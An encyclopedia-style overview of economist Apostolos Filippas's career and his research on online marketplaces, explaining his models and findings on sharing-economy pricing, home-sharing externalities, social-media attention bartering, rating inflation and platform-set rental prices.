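# Apostolos Filippas: Career and Research on Online Marketplaces

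## From computer science in Patras to NYU Stern and Fordham

Apostolos Filippas is an economist of technology at Fordham University's Gabelli School of Business in New York. He studies online marketplaces, the websites and apps on which independent buyers and sellers find each other and trade, such as Airbnb or a freelancing site. Economists call this work market design, the study of how a market's rules (its prices, ratings, search and matching) shape what people in it do. His best-known work is about ratings. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) traced how scores on a large freelancing site rose towards the maximum, and attributed more than half of one six-year rise to raters lowering their standards. He has also written on home and car rentals, who should set prices on a platform, social media, and lately the use of language models as stand-ins for people in economic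 experiments.

### Degrees and posts

Filippas earned his first degree, in computer science, from the University of Patras in Greece in 2012 and his doctorate from New York University's Stern School of Business in 2018. His NYU Stern page lists courses he taught from 2015 onwards in decision models, network analytics and data mining, and a commendation from the vice dean for doctoral education for his teaching in summer 2016.

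Between Stern and Fordham, Filippas held a post that short biographies tend to omit. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Five New Faculty Bring Mix of Research Insight, Corporate Experience* introduced him as an assistant professor in the school's business faculty for 2018–19, his first professional appointment. He joined Fordham in 2019. Fordham University's *Apostolos Filippas* page, as of July 2026, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Apostolos Filippas* page, as of September, list him as an assistant professor at Fordham, the entry-level rank for American professors. He is also an outside affiliate of the MIT initiative, a research group on the economics of digital technology.

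He also holds the title of Christopher Blake Distinguished Research Scholar in Business at Fordham. The title appears to be fairly recent, since Fordham University's page did not list it in April 2024. It is presumably named after Christopher R. Blake, who taught finance at Fordham from 1991, according to an obituary in Fordham News. He holds it in addition to his rank as a professor, just as a colleague with a similar title, named for Patricia Ramsey, is listed as an associate professor in Fordham News (2025).

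Sources describe the field of his doctorate in three ways. Fordham and his old Stern page call it "Business Administration"; MIT calls it "Operations Management and Information Systems"; Stevens called it "Information Systems". The strongest evidence is NYU Stern's *PhD Student Research* page, which lists graduates by field and puts Filippas under information systems, with the year 2018 and Stevens as his destination. According to NYU Stern's *Doctoral Programs* page, one department runs the doctorates in information systems, operations management and statistics, which probably explains MIT's longer wording. "Business administration" is most likely the broad label for a business school doctorate. The list of graduates doesn't name advisers, and the papers he wrote with Stern professors don't establish who supervised him.

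### An economist in an information systems department

Information systems began as the business school's branch of computing and has since broadened. NYU describes it as a multidisciplinary field concerned with how information technology changes data, products, the organization of work and the way people interact. Its doctoral students specialize in economics, technical work or behavior. According to an older NYU Stern page, *Doctoral Program in Information Systems*, every first-year student took microeconomics, behavioral research methods, probability and statistics, and a course on technical foundations, then chose a concentration in the second year.

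An economist who studies platforms fits in here because the rules of a market like Airbnb or a freelancing site are software. That software ranks the search results, averages the star ratings, suggests prices, and records what every buyer and seller does. The questions are about economic incentives, but answering them requires access to very large logs of behavior and the skill to analyze them. NYU counts its faculty's ties with digital, banking, advertising and media companies among the attractions of the doctorate, since those companies supply data. *Reputation Inflation* uses more than a decade of one marketplace's records, which no outsider could have collected as completely from the public site.

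The field also mixes the publishing habits of economics and computer science, and a study often appears three times, as a working paper, a conference paper and a journal article. Researchers circulate a working paper before a journal has accepted it, and may revise it for years. Many economists use the series of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization, which prints a notice on its working papers that they have not been peer-reviewed. Computer scientists treat selective conferences as serious publication, and they meet economists at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). The journal article usually comes last. *Reputation Inflation* was at EC in 2018, in the NBER series in May 2019 and in the journal *Marketing Science* in 2022, so all three dates are correct. A journal article can also have two dates. *Owning, Using and Renting*,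 a paper on the sharing economy, is dated 2019 on Filippas's Stern page and 2020 on his Fordham page, probably because it appeared online before it appeared in print.

### Two papers from the doctoral years

Filippas's first journal article, *Strength in Numbers* (Filippas and Lappas, 2017), is closer to computer science than to economics. It addresses sentiment classification, the task of automatically deciding whether a text is favorable or unfavorable. The paper used big data to simplify the task, since with enough examples a simple algorithm can replace a more complicated one. Stevens Institute of Technology's *The B-School Computer Scientist Helping Companies* describes his coauthor, Theodoros Lappas, as a computer scientist in a business school. The same school hired Filippas a year after the paper was published. He returned to sentiment classification in *Reputation Inflation*, where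 the researchers needed to know whether customers' written comments had grown warmer as fast as their star ratings had.

The other paper is economic theory, written with Arne Rogde Gramstad of the University of Oslo. In *A Model of Pricing in the Sharing Economy*, Filippas and Gramstad (2016) asked how someone should price a spare room or a handmade bag when customers find out about it mainly through other customers. They presented the paper in Dublin at the International Conference on Information Systems, the field's main general meeting, and won the best paper award in the track on crowdsourcing, crowdfunding and the sharing economy.

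The model follows one seller who cannot advertise and controls only her price. In each period one potential customer comes along, with a single chance to discover her and buy. How likely he is to discover her depends on her current awareness *a*, which changes by a simple rule:

aₜ₊₁ = δaₜ + kxₜ

Here xₜ is 1 if she made a sale in period *t* and 0 otherwise, *k* is the boost in awareness from a sale, and δ is the share of awareness that carries over from one period to the next. If δ is 0.9, about a third of a sale's boost is left ten periods later. A customer who discovers her buys if he values the product at more than her price *p*. She doesn't know his valuation, only the distribution *F* (with density *f*) it is drawn from.

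A sale therefore brings her two things, the money now and a better chance that later customers will find her. Write V¹ for the value of her future business after a sale, V⁰ for its value without one, *c* for her cost of serving a customer and β for the weight she puts on the next period. Her best price then satisfies

p − (1 − F(p))/f(p) = c − β(V¹ − V⁰)

The left side is the extra revenue from selling slightly more. An ordinary monopolist would set it equal to cost. This seller acts as if her cost were lower by the discounted value of the awareness that a sale creates. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and serving a customer costs nothing. If she has no future sales to consider, she charges 0.50. If a sale adds 0.20 to the discounted value of her later business, she charges 0.40.

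Most of the paper's results depend on when that extra value is large. For a short-lived product, such as a seasonal one, it is large at the start and zero in the last period, when there are no later customers to attract. Prices therefore start low and tend to rise, which marketing researchers call penetration pricing. The upward trend is a result of the model, not an assumption, and the actual price path depends on who happens to buy.

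For a seller with no end date, the price no longer rises steadily with awareness. A seller whom hardly anyone knows charges a high price, since the boost from one sale will probably fade before the next customer arrives, so she may as well earn what she can from the few who find her. A very popular seller also charges a high price, since awareness of her more or less sustains itself. Prices are lowest in between, near the tipping point between lasting popularity and obscurity, where each sale matters most. The platform's fee adds a second margin on top of the seller's, a standard problem called double marginalization. Filippas and Gramstad found that a platform would want to charge higher fees to both niche and popular sellers, though its fees would vary less than the sellers' prices.

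Luck has a large effect here. Two sellers with the same product and costs can end up with very different results because one of them met a few willing customers early. In older models of how products spread, in the tradition of Frank Bass's 1969 paper, the parameters largely determine the path in advance. Filippas and Gramstad offered awareness as a complement to the usual explanations, which are bad timing, poor management and low quality, and did not claim that luck explains everything.

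The model's assumptions have some outside support. The paper cites research on microfinance in which borrowers were seven times as likely to tell other households about the loans as people who knew of them but had not borrowed. It also cites an experiment on the travel site Expedia, where a higher place in the search results raised a hotel's sales but made no difference among people who had already clicked on it, which suggests that the ranking worked by helping people discover the hotel. The evidence for the pricing results is thin. The only illustration compares the Amazon price of a rechargeable electric lighter with Google searches for such lighters. Both fluctuate a lot, and the authors called the evidence anecdotal at best. The model also rules out advertising. On a platform that sells sponsored listings, a seller near the tipping point could buy attention instead of cutting her price,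 and the model would need another choice variable.

### Horton, and a second line of work on prices

Models like this one can show that an explanation is consistent. To test whether it is true of a real marketplace, researchers need to see what happens when the rules change, and much of Filippas's later work depends on two ways of doing that. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign real participants to different conditions in their ordinary setting. For example, some sellers get a new pricing tool and others don't. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between large groups most likely comes from the tool. A quasi-experiment treats a real rule change as an experiment, but without random assignment. In *Reputation Inflation*, the marketplace had been collecting private ratings of workers for ten months when it began showing averages of them to prospective employers,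 and the researchers compared the ratings before and after. Something else may have changed at the same time, which makes such a comparison weaker. The researchers noted that the new information might really have improved hiring, and they checked for this using the tone of written comments.

His main collaborator in this work has been John Horton, an economist who was at NYU Stern when they began publishing together and later moved to MIT. Horton had been writing about online labor markets since at least 2010. Their first joint paper concerned an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Filippas gave Patrick Verel of Fordham's news office the example of Airbnb guests who don't know the building, bother the neighbors with questions and hold parties later at night than residents do. A host who thinks only of the rent will therefore take in more guests than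 the building as a whole would want.

The joint papers, by the year in which each first appeared at a conference, in a journal or as a working paper, run as follows:

- 2017: *The Tragedy of Your Upstairs Neighbors*, by the two of them, on home-sharing and the people next door (EC).
- 2018: *Reputation Inflation*, with Joseph Golden of the company Collage.com, on why ratings rise (EC, then *Marketing Science* in 2022).
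- 2019: *Owning, Using and Renting*, with the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser, on what happens to ownership when renting gets easy (*Management Science*).
- 2021: *The Production and Consumption of Social Media*, with the economic theorist Elliot Lipnowski and Prasanna Parasurama, then a doctoral student at Stern, on how users trade attention (NBER).

The work on language models came later. His Stern page, which dates from about the time he moved to Fordham, also lists two field experiments with Horton that were then in progress. One, with Tommaso Bondi, was on the effects of reputation inflation, and the other, with Emma van Inwegen, was on how workers respond when their prices are uncompetitive.

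Filippas's other main strand of research, in which Horton had no part, was on pricing. With Arun Sundararajan and Srikanth Jagabathula, both professors at NYU Stern, he studied whether a rental marketplace should set prices itself or leave them to the owners. They presented a randomized trial at EC in 2019 under the title *Managing Market Mechanism Transitions*. The journal version appeared in *Management Science* in 2023 as *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces and the Value of User Control*.

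## Models of renting, home-sharing and social media

Filippas's theoretical papers with Horton study things that used to be hard to trade, such as the idle hours of a lawnmower, a few nights in an apartment, and a reader's attention. In each paper, they write down what each person gains and loses from every choice, then look for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody would do better by choosing differently. The conclusions follow from the assumptions by algebra, so any doubt about the conclusions is mostly doubt about the assumptions.

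### Who owns and who rents

*Owning, Using, and Renting* (Filippas, Horton and Zeckhauser, 2020) shows that ownership can rise or fall when rental sites take off. Many people had expected it to fall, because neighbors who share drills need fewer of them. The paper is the finished version of a first analysis, *Owning, Using and Renting*, that Horton and Zeckhauser (2016) released without Filippas.

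People in the model differ in one number, α, the share of her time that a person would use the good if she owned it. Using it for a share *x* of her time is worth this much to her:

2αx − x²

The second term reflects the time she could have spent on something else. Her best choice is x = α, which is worth α² to her, so she buys the good only if α² is more than the price *p*.

When owners can rent the good out at no cost, a renter uses it for a share α − *r*/2 of her time, where *r* is the rental rate for the good's whole working life. Someone who uses the good a tenth of the time pays a tenth of *r*. An owner also cuts her use to α − *r*/2, because she gives up rental income whenever she uses the good herself.

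In the short run, ownership is fixed. If the existing goods could satisfy everyone at a rental rate of zero, the rate falls to zero. Otherwise, it settles where every good is in constant use.

In the long run, people can reconsider whether to own or rent. An owner is better off than a renter with the same α by exactly r − p, the rental rate minus the purchase price. If renting is cheaper than buying, some owners give up their goods and rent, which pushes the rental rate up. If renting is more expensive, some renters buy. This continues until r = p. Ownership therefore falls if the short-run rental rate was below the purchase price, and rises if it was above.

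Both cases appear in an invented example of 100 people whose α is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Values are in units of $1,000, so someone with an α of 0.6 would pay up to $360 to own the good. "Use" is the number of goods that, in constant use, would supply the same hours.

| | Good costs $360 | Good costs $640 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners before renting | 40 | 20 |
| Use before renting | 32 | 18 |
| Short-run rental rate | $211 | $735 |
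| Use in the short run | 40 | 20 |
| Owners in the long run | 34 | 23 |
| Use in the long run | 34 | 23 |

At both prices, total use ends higher than it began, because people who went without the good can now rent it for some of the time. Under the model's equations, consumption always expands in the short run but not always in the long run, although Filippas and colleagues write that it always does. If all 100 people have an α of 0.9 and the good costs $500, everyone buys one and total use is 90. Once they can rent, each hour of use has a price, so everyone cuts back to 0.65 and 65 goods are enough. They are all better off but use the good less, much as someone who sells her car and pays by the trip may travel less. Consumption grows in the long run only if enough people were going without the good before they could rent it.

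Renting something out takes money and effort and wears the item down. The paper calls these burdens bring-to-market costs. For an apartment, they include finding a guest, cleaning and handing over the keys. If they total γ over a full lifetime of renting, the owner keeps only r − γ. When γ is more than 2√p, no rental market appears. Nearly every household owns scissors and hardly ever uses them, but so few people lack a pair that renting one out would not be worth the effort.

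Where a market exists, bring-to-market costs work like a sales tax. The rental rate rises by less than γ, so owners and renters share the burden. Anyone who buys a good purely to rent it out then loses money, unless she can do it more cheaply at scale, as a hotel or a tuxedo shop can. Owners don't pay these costs on their own use, so the heaviest users become the owners. Without the costs, it would make no difference who owned the good. Filippas later used the same idea in a pricing experiment on a vehicle-rental site.

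The long-run result depends most on the assumption that the purchase price stays fixed as ownership changes. This is reasonable for drills, since factories can make more, but much less so for apartments in a crowded city, where the prospect of rental income may bid up the price. The authors concede in a note that when more of a good can't readily be produced, some owners may rent theirs out full-time, which never happens in the basic model.

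They also surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks, about goods such as barbecue grills and tuxedos. In 411 answers, each from one person about one good, people who expected to use a good more were more likely to own it. The link was modest. They estimated that doubling expected use went with a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of owning the good, or 1.8 points if their logarithms are natural ones. Most non-owners said they wouldn't use the good enough. The only exceptions were high-end headphones and vacation homes, for which more non-owners cited their income.

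A second set of 489 answers concerned how people use things. A hammer, for example, is needed for a few minutes without warning, while a tuxedo is worn for a whole evening planned months ahead. People were more likely to own goods they used unpredictably, by about 14 points per standard deviation, and the effect was about as large for goods used in short bursts. This fits the idea that such goods are hard to rent. But the survey is about why people own things, so it can't show how ownership changes after a rental site opens. Filippas told Verel that the world without ownership which pundits had predicted had not arrived, and that "we'll find out in a few years" whether ownership would grow or shrink.

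### Who should decide about home-sharing

An apartment host's guests can also disturb the neighbors. Horton began working on this problem before Filippas did. In *Does Airbnb hosting beggar your neighbor?*, a blog post replying to a newspaper column, Horton (2014) argued that the cost to neighbors does not make Airbnb inefficient. A draft the next year, *The Tragedy of Your Upstairs Neighbors* (Horton, 2015), argued that competing building owners would set efficient rules. Filippas and Horton then expanded the paper into a comparison of who should have the right to decide on hosting. This version first appeared as a two-page conference abstract (Filippas and Horton, 2017), and the *Journal of Public Economics* has since asked for revisions. *The Tragedy of Your Upstairs Neighbors* (Filippas and Horton, 2018) gives the fullest account.

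Each building in the model has one more tenant than *n*, so every tenant has *n* neighbors. A host earns the going price *p* and bears a personal cost *c*, which differs from tenant to tenant. Her guests cost each neighbor an amount *e*. Society gains from her hosting only if

p ≥ c + ne

If each tenant decides for herself, she ignores the last term and hosts whenever p is at least c. In an invented example, a tenant would earn $3,000 a year from guests at a personal cost of $2,000, and each of her 20 neighbors would pay $100 to avoid having the guests there. She hosts because she gains $1,000, but her neighbors lose $2,000 in total, so there is too much hosting.

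In the model, a city government cares about its residents but not about visitors, who don't vote there. Like a monopolist, it limits hosting more than the nuisance justifies, because scarcity raises the price that guests pay residents.

The third possibility is that each building's owner sets one rule for the whole building. Tenants who want to host move to buildings that allow it, and the others move to buildings that don't. In a building where everyone hosts, our tenant has to put up with the guests of 20 neighbors, which costs her $2,000, the same amount that her own guests cost those neighbors in total. She will live there only if hosting earns her at least $4,000, so at $3,000 she picks a building that bans hosting. The people who cause the externality now bear it, and the amount of hosting is the same as a planner who counted guests and residents equally would choose.

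Building owners only want the highest rent and don't need to know anything about noise. If buildings that allow hosting could charge more, other owners would start allowing it until the difference disappeared, so in equilibrium rents don't depend on whether a building allows hosting.

Filippas and Horton tested that last prediction on 21,262 New York apartment listings from February 2017. The data did not include buildings' home-sharing rules, so they used permission to sublet as a stand-in. Apartments that allowed subletting cost about 10% more, but the difference disappeared after they controlled for size, location and other features. They call the result a precise zero, but that overstates its precision. Only about 1.1% of the listings allowed subletting, and one of the two main estimates is compatible with anything from an 8% discount to a 9% premium. A similar test on rules about dogs,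 with far more listings, gave a much more precise estimate near zero. Rents would also be equal if most tenants didn't care about the rule, so the test supports one step of the argument but does not test the sorting itself.

The authors acknowledge that the efficiency result depends most on the nuisance staying inside the building. They argue that noise fades quickly with distance and that problems such as worn-out hallways and weaker security are internal by nature. If some of the nuisance reaches the buildings on either side, the right amount of hosting is lower and rents depend on what those buildings allow. *In Search of Peace and Quiet*, a paper by other researchers on short-term rentals and house prices, argues that the net effect of such rentals on a neighborhood's amenities can be negative.

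A second difficulty is that the sorting requires tenants to move, which costs money. The authors simulated 3,000 tenants in 30 buildings, with owners adjusting rents and rules each year. When moving was free, fewer than 5% of tenants were still in the wrong kind of building after two rounds. When moving cost money, some tenants stayed where they were, and tenants lost roughly 1% of their gains from home-sharing for each 1% of a year's rent that a move cost. Tenants as a group were still better off. If similar people already live in the same buildings, as seems likely, fewer need to move.

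Scarce housing is a harder problem, because people can only sort themselves if there are apartments to move to. The model takes the number of apartments as given and assigns everyone a home. It treats higher rents as a transfer from tenants to landlords, which matters for fairness but not for efficiency. In defense of this, the paper cites a study of New York in which the average landlord would need to rent to guests for 216 nights a year to match a long-term tenant's rent, while the median listing was booked for 46. But the median doesn't show how many listings exceed 216 nights. The paper also cites an estimate that doubling Airbnb activity is associated with 1.8% higher rents. This seems the weakest part of the paper's case, because a family that can't find another affordable apartment has to live with whatever rule the landlord chooses.

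Filippas told Verel that the decision should be made for each building, by its owner or by a vote of its residents, rather than by individual tenants or the city. A student who is away all summer could then choose a building that allows guests, and a family with two children could choose one that doesn't. When Verel suggested that the city would be taking its hands off, Filippas disagreed, saying that letting every tenant decide would be hands-off and that his proposal was "one level away".

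His example was New York's co-ops, buildings whose residents own them jointly. They had long voted on such rules, he said, and most had banned Airbnb, probably because their residents valued privacy more than a little extra money. A vote differs somewhat from a landlord's decision, because a majority that mildly dislikes guests can outvote a minority that would gain a great deal from them. Filippas and Horton treat the two as equivalent because residents can sell their homes and buy into a building that suits them, but that is a much bigger step than changing a lease.

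### Following in order to be followed

Attention is the scarce resource on social media, and hardly anyone pays for it in money. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *The production and consumption of social media*, set out to explain why so many amateurs post anyway. *Management Science* published the paper in July 2026. Filippas and Horton wrote the first draft, from April 2021, alone. The working paper had four authors by its April 2025 revision (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2021, *The Production and Consumption of Social Media*), which also adds a test of a rival model from 2023.

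The central idea is attention bartering, in which users trade attention by becoming each other's audience, much as poets do at an open-mic night. Alice and Bob, for example, both write decent posts, but neither would read the other's without something in return. If Alice follows Bob on condition that he follows her, each gains a reader but has to do some dull reading.

Write *uᵢⱼ* for what user *i* gets from reading user *j*, which is negative if the posts aren't worth the time. Bartering costs *i* a further *cᵢ*, for checking that the other person keeps to the deal. If a share *mᵢ* of all users follow her, their attention is worth *bᵢA(mᵢ)* to her, where *A* rises more and more slowly. The value of one more follower is therefore *bᵢA′(mᵢ)*, and it is smaller for people who already have many. Two conditions define the equilibrium:

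- User *i* follows *j* for the posts alone if uᵢⱼ > 0, and doesn't if uᵢⱼ < 0.
- Users *i* and *j* barter if neither would follow the other for the posts alone and if, for both, one more follower is worth more than the cost: cᵢ − uᵢⱼ < bᵢA′(mᵢ) and cⱼ − uⱼᵢ < bⱼA′(mⱼ).

In the model, users don't barter for the attention of people who would follow them anyway. Bartering therefore never displaces ordinary following, and it leaves no one worse off. It does lower the average quality of posts, because people who would otherwise have stayed silent start posting.

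To find out who follows whom, the authors assume that everyone agrees on each user's ability, θ, so that uᵢⱼ = θⱼ. They also assume that *c* is the same for all users and that *b* equals 1. Users with θ above zero are stars. Everybody follows them, and they have no reason to barter.

Now take the best user who is not a star. Everyone below her would gladly barter with her, so she can choose, and she works down from the top. Each new partner's posts are a little worse and each new follower is worth a little less, so at some ability θ₁ she stops. With *G(θ)* as the share of users at or below θ, that point satisfies

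A′(G(0) − G(θ₁)) = c − θ₁

Everyone between θ₁ and zero faces the same calculation, so they form a club whose members all follow one another and barter with nobody lower down. The next club starts at θ₁, and so on down. Lower clubs are smaller because reading worse posts is worthwhile only for someone with few followers. Users with θ below c − A′(0) are lurkers, and no one will barter with them.

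In the paper's example, a fifth of users are stars and the rest form seven clubs. The equation gives about 28% of all users in the top club and 16% in the next. Members of the top club follow the stars and each other, about 48% of all users, while stars follow only other stars, or 20%. The number of accounts a user follows should therefore rise with ability and then drop sharply for the stars.

The clubs depend most on that shared ranking. If tastes differ, the general model can have many equilibria, and it is less clear who barters with whom. The claim that nobody loses also assumes that posts stay within the clubs. The authors note that an algorithm that spreads posts more widely could make other users worse off.

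Filippas and colleagues looked for the drop on #EconTwitter, the community of economists and interested amateurs on Twitter (now X). They chose it because its members have fairly similar tastes. They started from a public list of economists, added accounts that at least three of them followed, and removed inactive accounts and extreme cases, which left 55,966 users. The median user had 2,004 followers and followed 913 accounts. They measured a user's ability by how often other people had put that user on a Twitter reading list, adjusted for how much the user had tweeted.

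The drop also appears in the data. Susan Athey and David Autor, two economists in the highest ability group, followed only 875 and 176 accounts. Low-ability users followed back most of their followers, while those at the very top followed back fewer than 0.5%. The model fits less well for the accounts that stars follow. In the model, all of these accounts follow the star back, but in the data only about 25% did for high-ability users, compared with 45% for those in the middle. The authors suggest that differences in taste among the stars would explain this. Two standard network models, in which popular accounts attract still more followers, did not produce the drop. One of them includes following back, but with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on ability, so it was not a very demanding comparison.

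In a sample of 4 million pairs of accounts, the odds that one user followed another were about 70 times higher if the second followed the first. This estimate controls for ability, mutual connections and similar profiles. But friends and colleagues also follow each other, and data from a single point in time can't show whether two users did so out of friendship or as barter.

The researchers therefore asked people directly, in surveys of 496 Twitter users and 505 Instagram users:

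| "I'm more likely to…" | Twitter: agree | Twitter: disagree | Instagram: agree | Instagram: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| follow someone who followed me | 57% | 28% | 63% | 22% |
| unfollow someone who unfollowed me | 61% | 23% | 70% | 15% |
| engage with someone who engages with me | 65% | 18% | 71% | 16% |

Agreement was even higher when the questions were about people in general, perhaps because respondents didn't like to admit to the habit themselves. The answers about unfollowing matter most, since a barter needs some penalty for backing out. But only about 20% of the Twitter users said they typically notice whether someone follows them when they look at that person's profile. If so few people check, some users probably follow back just to be polite.

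## What platform data and field experiments showed about ratings and prices

For his research on marketplaces, Filippas had years of platform records or experiments in which platforms randomly assigned their users to different rules, which gave him more evidence than a single snapshot of Twitter.

### Why ratings kept rising

*Reputation Inflation* studies a freelancing site where employers who end a contract can score the worker from one to five stars on six criteria, such as skills and communication, and write a comment. About 82% of employers have done so. In their December 2020 draft, Filippas and colleagues reported that the average score rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with almost half of the rise in 2007 alone. The share of contracts with perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. The introduction says this increase took six years, but the two percentages seem to come from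 the start and end of a sample spanning more than nine years. Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers had data over time.

Rising scores could simply mean happier employers, since the site may have attracted better workers or improved its search. To find out, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that inflates more slowly than the stars, and they used the comments. They trained an algorithm on comments and scores from a short early period, much as Filippas had done for sentiment classification in his first article. It learned how many stars went with which words at that time. Applied to later comments, it predicts the stars those employers would have given by the old standard. If the average score rises by ΔS and the predicted score by ΔP, then

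share due to inflation = (ΔS − ΔP) / ΔS

If the average score rises from 3.8 to 4.8 while the score predicted from the comments rises from 3.8 to 4.2, higher employer satisfaction accounts for 0.4 stars of the increase. Lower standards account for the other 0.6 stars, or 60%.

The estimated share of the rise in ratings that is due to inflation has changed between versions. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017), in *Reputation in the Long-Run*, put it at 35–45% or more. In 2019, Filippas and colleagues raised it to more than 50% of the increase over six years, and they kept that figure in 2020. In the abstract of the 2022 journal article, they attribute "much of" the rise to inflation and give no percentage. If the comments have also become kinder than employers feel, all these figures are too low. The method depends on words keeping their meaning, as does a cruder check that needs no algorithm.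 Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The site also asked employers for a private score, which at first neither the worker nor other employers could see. Over the ten months before the site changed that rule, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same contracts rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Hardly anyone did the opposite. This is the most direct evidence in the study because it compares the same person's private and public ratings of the same job.

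Kindness or fear of an argument can explain why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising, which requires bad ratings to become harder and harder to give. When the average rating was 3.74, four stars marked a worker as slightly above average. Between 2014 and May 2016, only about 9% of contracts got four stars or less, so the same score marked a worker as one of the worst on the site.

In the model, an employer benefits somewhat from rating truthfully but bears part of the harm that a bad rating does to the worker, through guilt or the worker's complaints. The harm depends on how future employers will interpret the score, which depends on how everyone else rates. Once some employers inflate their ratings, low scores become rarer and look worse, so other employers have more reason to inflate theirs. The model has a single stable equilibrium, in which ratings are inflated regardless of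 the quality of the work. Inflation should be weaker where the rated party can't make the rater feel the harm, which may be why ratings of products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out.

In the quasi-experiment, the site released averages of the private scores in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. This change should have raised private scores if employers cared about workers' prospects, but not if they only feared retaliation. The scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the average score would reach the maximum in about seven years at that pace.

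By 2020, Filippas and his coauthors read this as evidence of kindness, which seems a little too strong because employers may not have understood or trusted the batching. In the 2019 version, they also acknowledged that workers now had a reason to press employers for good private scores. Whatever the reason, scores still inflated once they mattered to workers, even though workers couldn't see who gave them. Filippas and his coauthors describe a tension between giving ratings consequences and keeping them informative, and they leave open whether a better design could avoid it.

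Xiang Hui, Tobias Klein and Konrad Stahl, by contrast, found that ratings on eBay can remain very informative. The two findings mostly don't conflict. Inflation means that a score of 4.8 no longer means what it did ten years ago, but a buyer choosing today only needs better sellers to have better scores than worse ones. The median eBay seller has 100% positive ratings and the seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21%. Even a gap this small can be informative when sellers have many ratings. A seller who gets a bad rating from 2% of her customers has an 87% chance of at least one bad rating in 100. A freelancer with the same failure rate and only ten ratings has an 18% chance, so small gaps are much less useful on a site where people do few jobs.

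The eBay finding counts against the strongest form of the claim, Filippas and colleagues' 2019 statement that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". In the 2020 abstract, they said only that such systems become less informative in the long run, which is easier to defend.

### Who should set the price of a rental car

Raters on the freelancing site could lower their standards because the site let them choose the scores. Sellers usually set their own prices too, and a platform that thinks they price badly may want to set prices itself. *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2023, *Management Science*) reported what happened when a vehicle-rental platform tried this.

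On that platform, people rent out their own vehicles, usually for less than a day, and renters unlock them with a phone. About 65% of the vehicles were rented for less than 30% of the time their owners offered them. About 70% of owners changed their price at most once a month. The platform took a percentage of each rental and suspected that poor pricing was keeping vehicles idle. To raise revenue, it built an algorithm that adjusted prices based on supply and demand.

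It tested the algorithm in one of its largest markets, where it assigned owners at random to three groups. One group went on setting its own prices. In the second, the platform set every price. The third had partial control, which meant that owners could raise or lower the platform's price by up to 30%. The December 2021 draft by Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan (2021) gives these changes in income, compared with owners who set their own prices:

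| | Platform sets the price | Partial control |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +53.2% | slightly smaller gain |
| Revenue per rented hour | −26.2% | −12.9% |
| Revenue per mile driven | −36.1% | −23.3% |
| Revenue per rental | −15.0% | −2.5% |

Owners earned more because the algorithm set lower prices and renters used the vehicles more. The middle column implies roughly twice as many rented hours and 2.4 times as many miles.

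Whether an owner gained depended on her bring-to-market costs, such as wear on the vehicle. An owner who used to take in $1,000 from 2,000 miles of driving might take in $1,532 from about 4,800 miles under the new prices. If each mile costs her 10 cents in wear, her profit rises from $800 to about $1,050. At 25 cents a mile, it falls from $500 to about $330. The platform earned a share of revenue and bore none of the wear, so it had no incentive to have its algorithm treat owners with high wear costs differently from those with low ones.

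According to the same draft, owners under full central pricing, who could no longer set their own prices, left the platform at a 30.5% higher rate than the control group, offered their vehicles 18.9% less and canceled 19.8% more bookings. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the draft's introduction does not distinguish percentages from percentage points. If 20% of the control group had left, a 30.5% increase would mean that about 26% of the owners under central pricing left, while an increase of 30.5 percentage points would mean that about half did. The journal abstract confirms the direction of all three effects but not their size.

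The introduction's figures for partial control have another problem. According to the introduction, owners with partial control left at a 50.7% lower rate than owners under full central pricing, offered their vehicles 54.7% more and canceled 36.4% fewer bookings. Taken literally, this would mean that they left less often and offered their vehicles more than owners who had never lost control. But Filippas and colleagues write that both groups reacted in the same direction, and that owners with partial control reacted less strongly. The figures make sense if they compare the sizes of these reactions, so that partial control roughly halved the effects on exit and availability and cut the effect on cancellations by about a third.

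Owners who left could distort two of these results. An owner who leaves with rentals still booked may have to cancel them, so one departure could raise both the exit and cancellation figures. And if the revenue averages cover only the owners who stayed, they overstate the gain. Suppose 100 owners earn $100 each, 20 leave because of the new prices, and the rest earn 53.2% more. Total revenue would then rise by only about 23%. The owners who left probably had the highest costs, so the average gain among those who stayed would be little evidence of how the new prices affected them.

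By the end of the experiment, 41.8% of the owners with partial control had raised the platform's price. The authors take this as a sign that costs differ a lot between owners and that central pricing suited some of them. That seems right, but owners on this platform had rarely changed even the prices they set themselves, so some may have accepted the new ones out of habit.

After seeing the results, the platform dropped its plan for full central pricing and introduced partial control across the whole market. Because this put every owner under the new system, it removed a distortion in the experiment, where owners in the two groups had competed with each other. If the algorithm cut the price of one car and a renter chose it over a control-group car on the same street, the experiment recorded a gain for one group and a loss for the other, although total rentals did not rise.

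The researchers measured the market-wide change with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one market with the change over the same period in a group without the new rule. Their most conservative estimates were that vehicle use rose 27% and revenue rose 11.8%. Owners raised the platform's prices by an average of 3% to 6% over the following year and a half. The revenue estimate is far below the experiment's and is a better guide to what another platform might expect, even though it isn't based on random assignment.

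These findings come from one platform and one algorithm, which lowered prices. Owners might have reacted less to an algorithm that raised them. A theoretical paper, *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms*, finds that when a platform earns its money from commissions, neither the platform nor the sellers should always set the price. The platform can keep competition from pushing prices too low or too high, but it can't see each seller's costs. Partial control is a practical compromise, since every adjustment gives the platform some information about those costs.

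### Paying to be noticed

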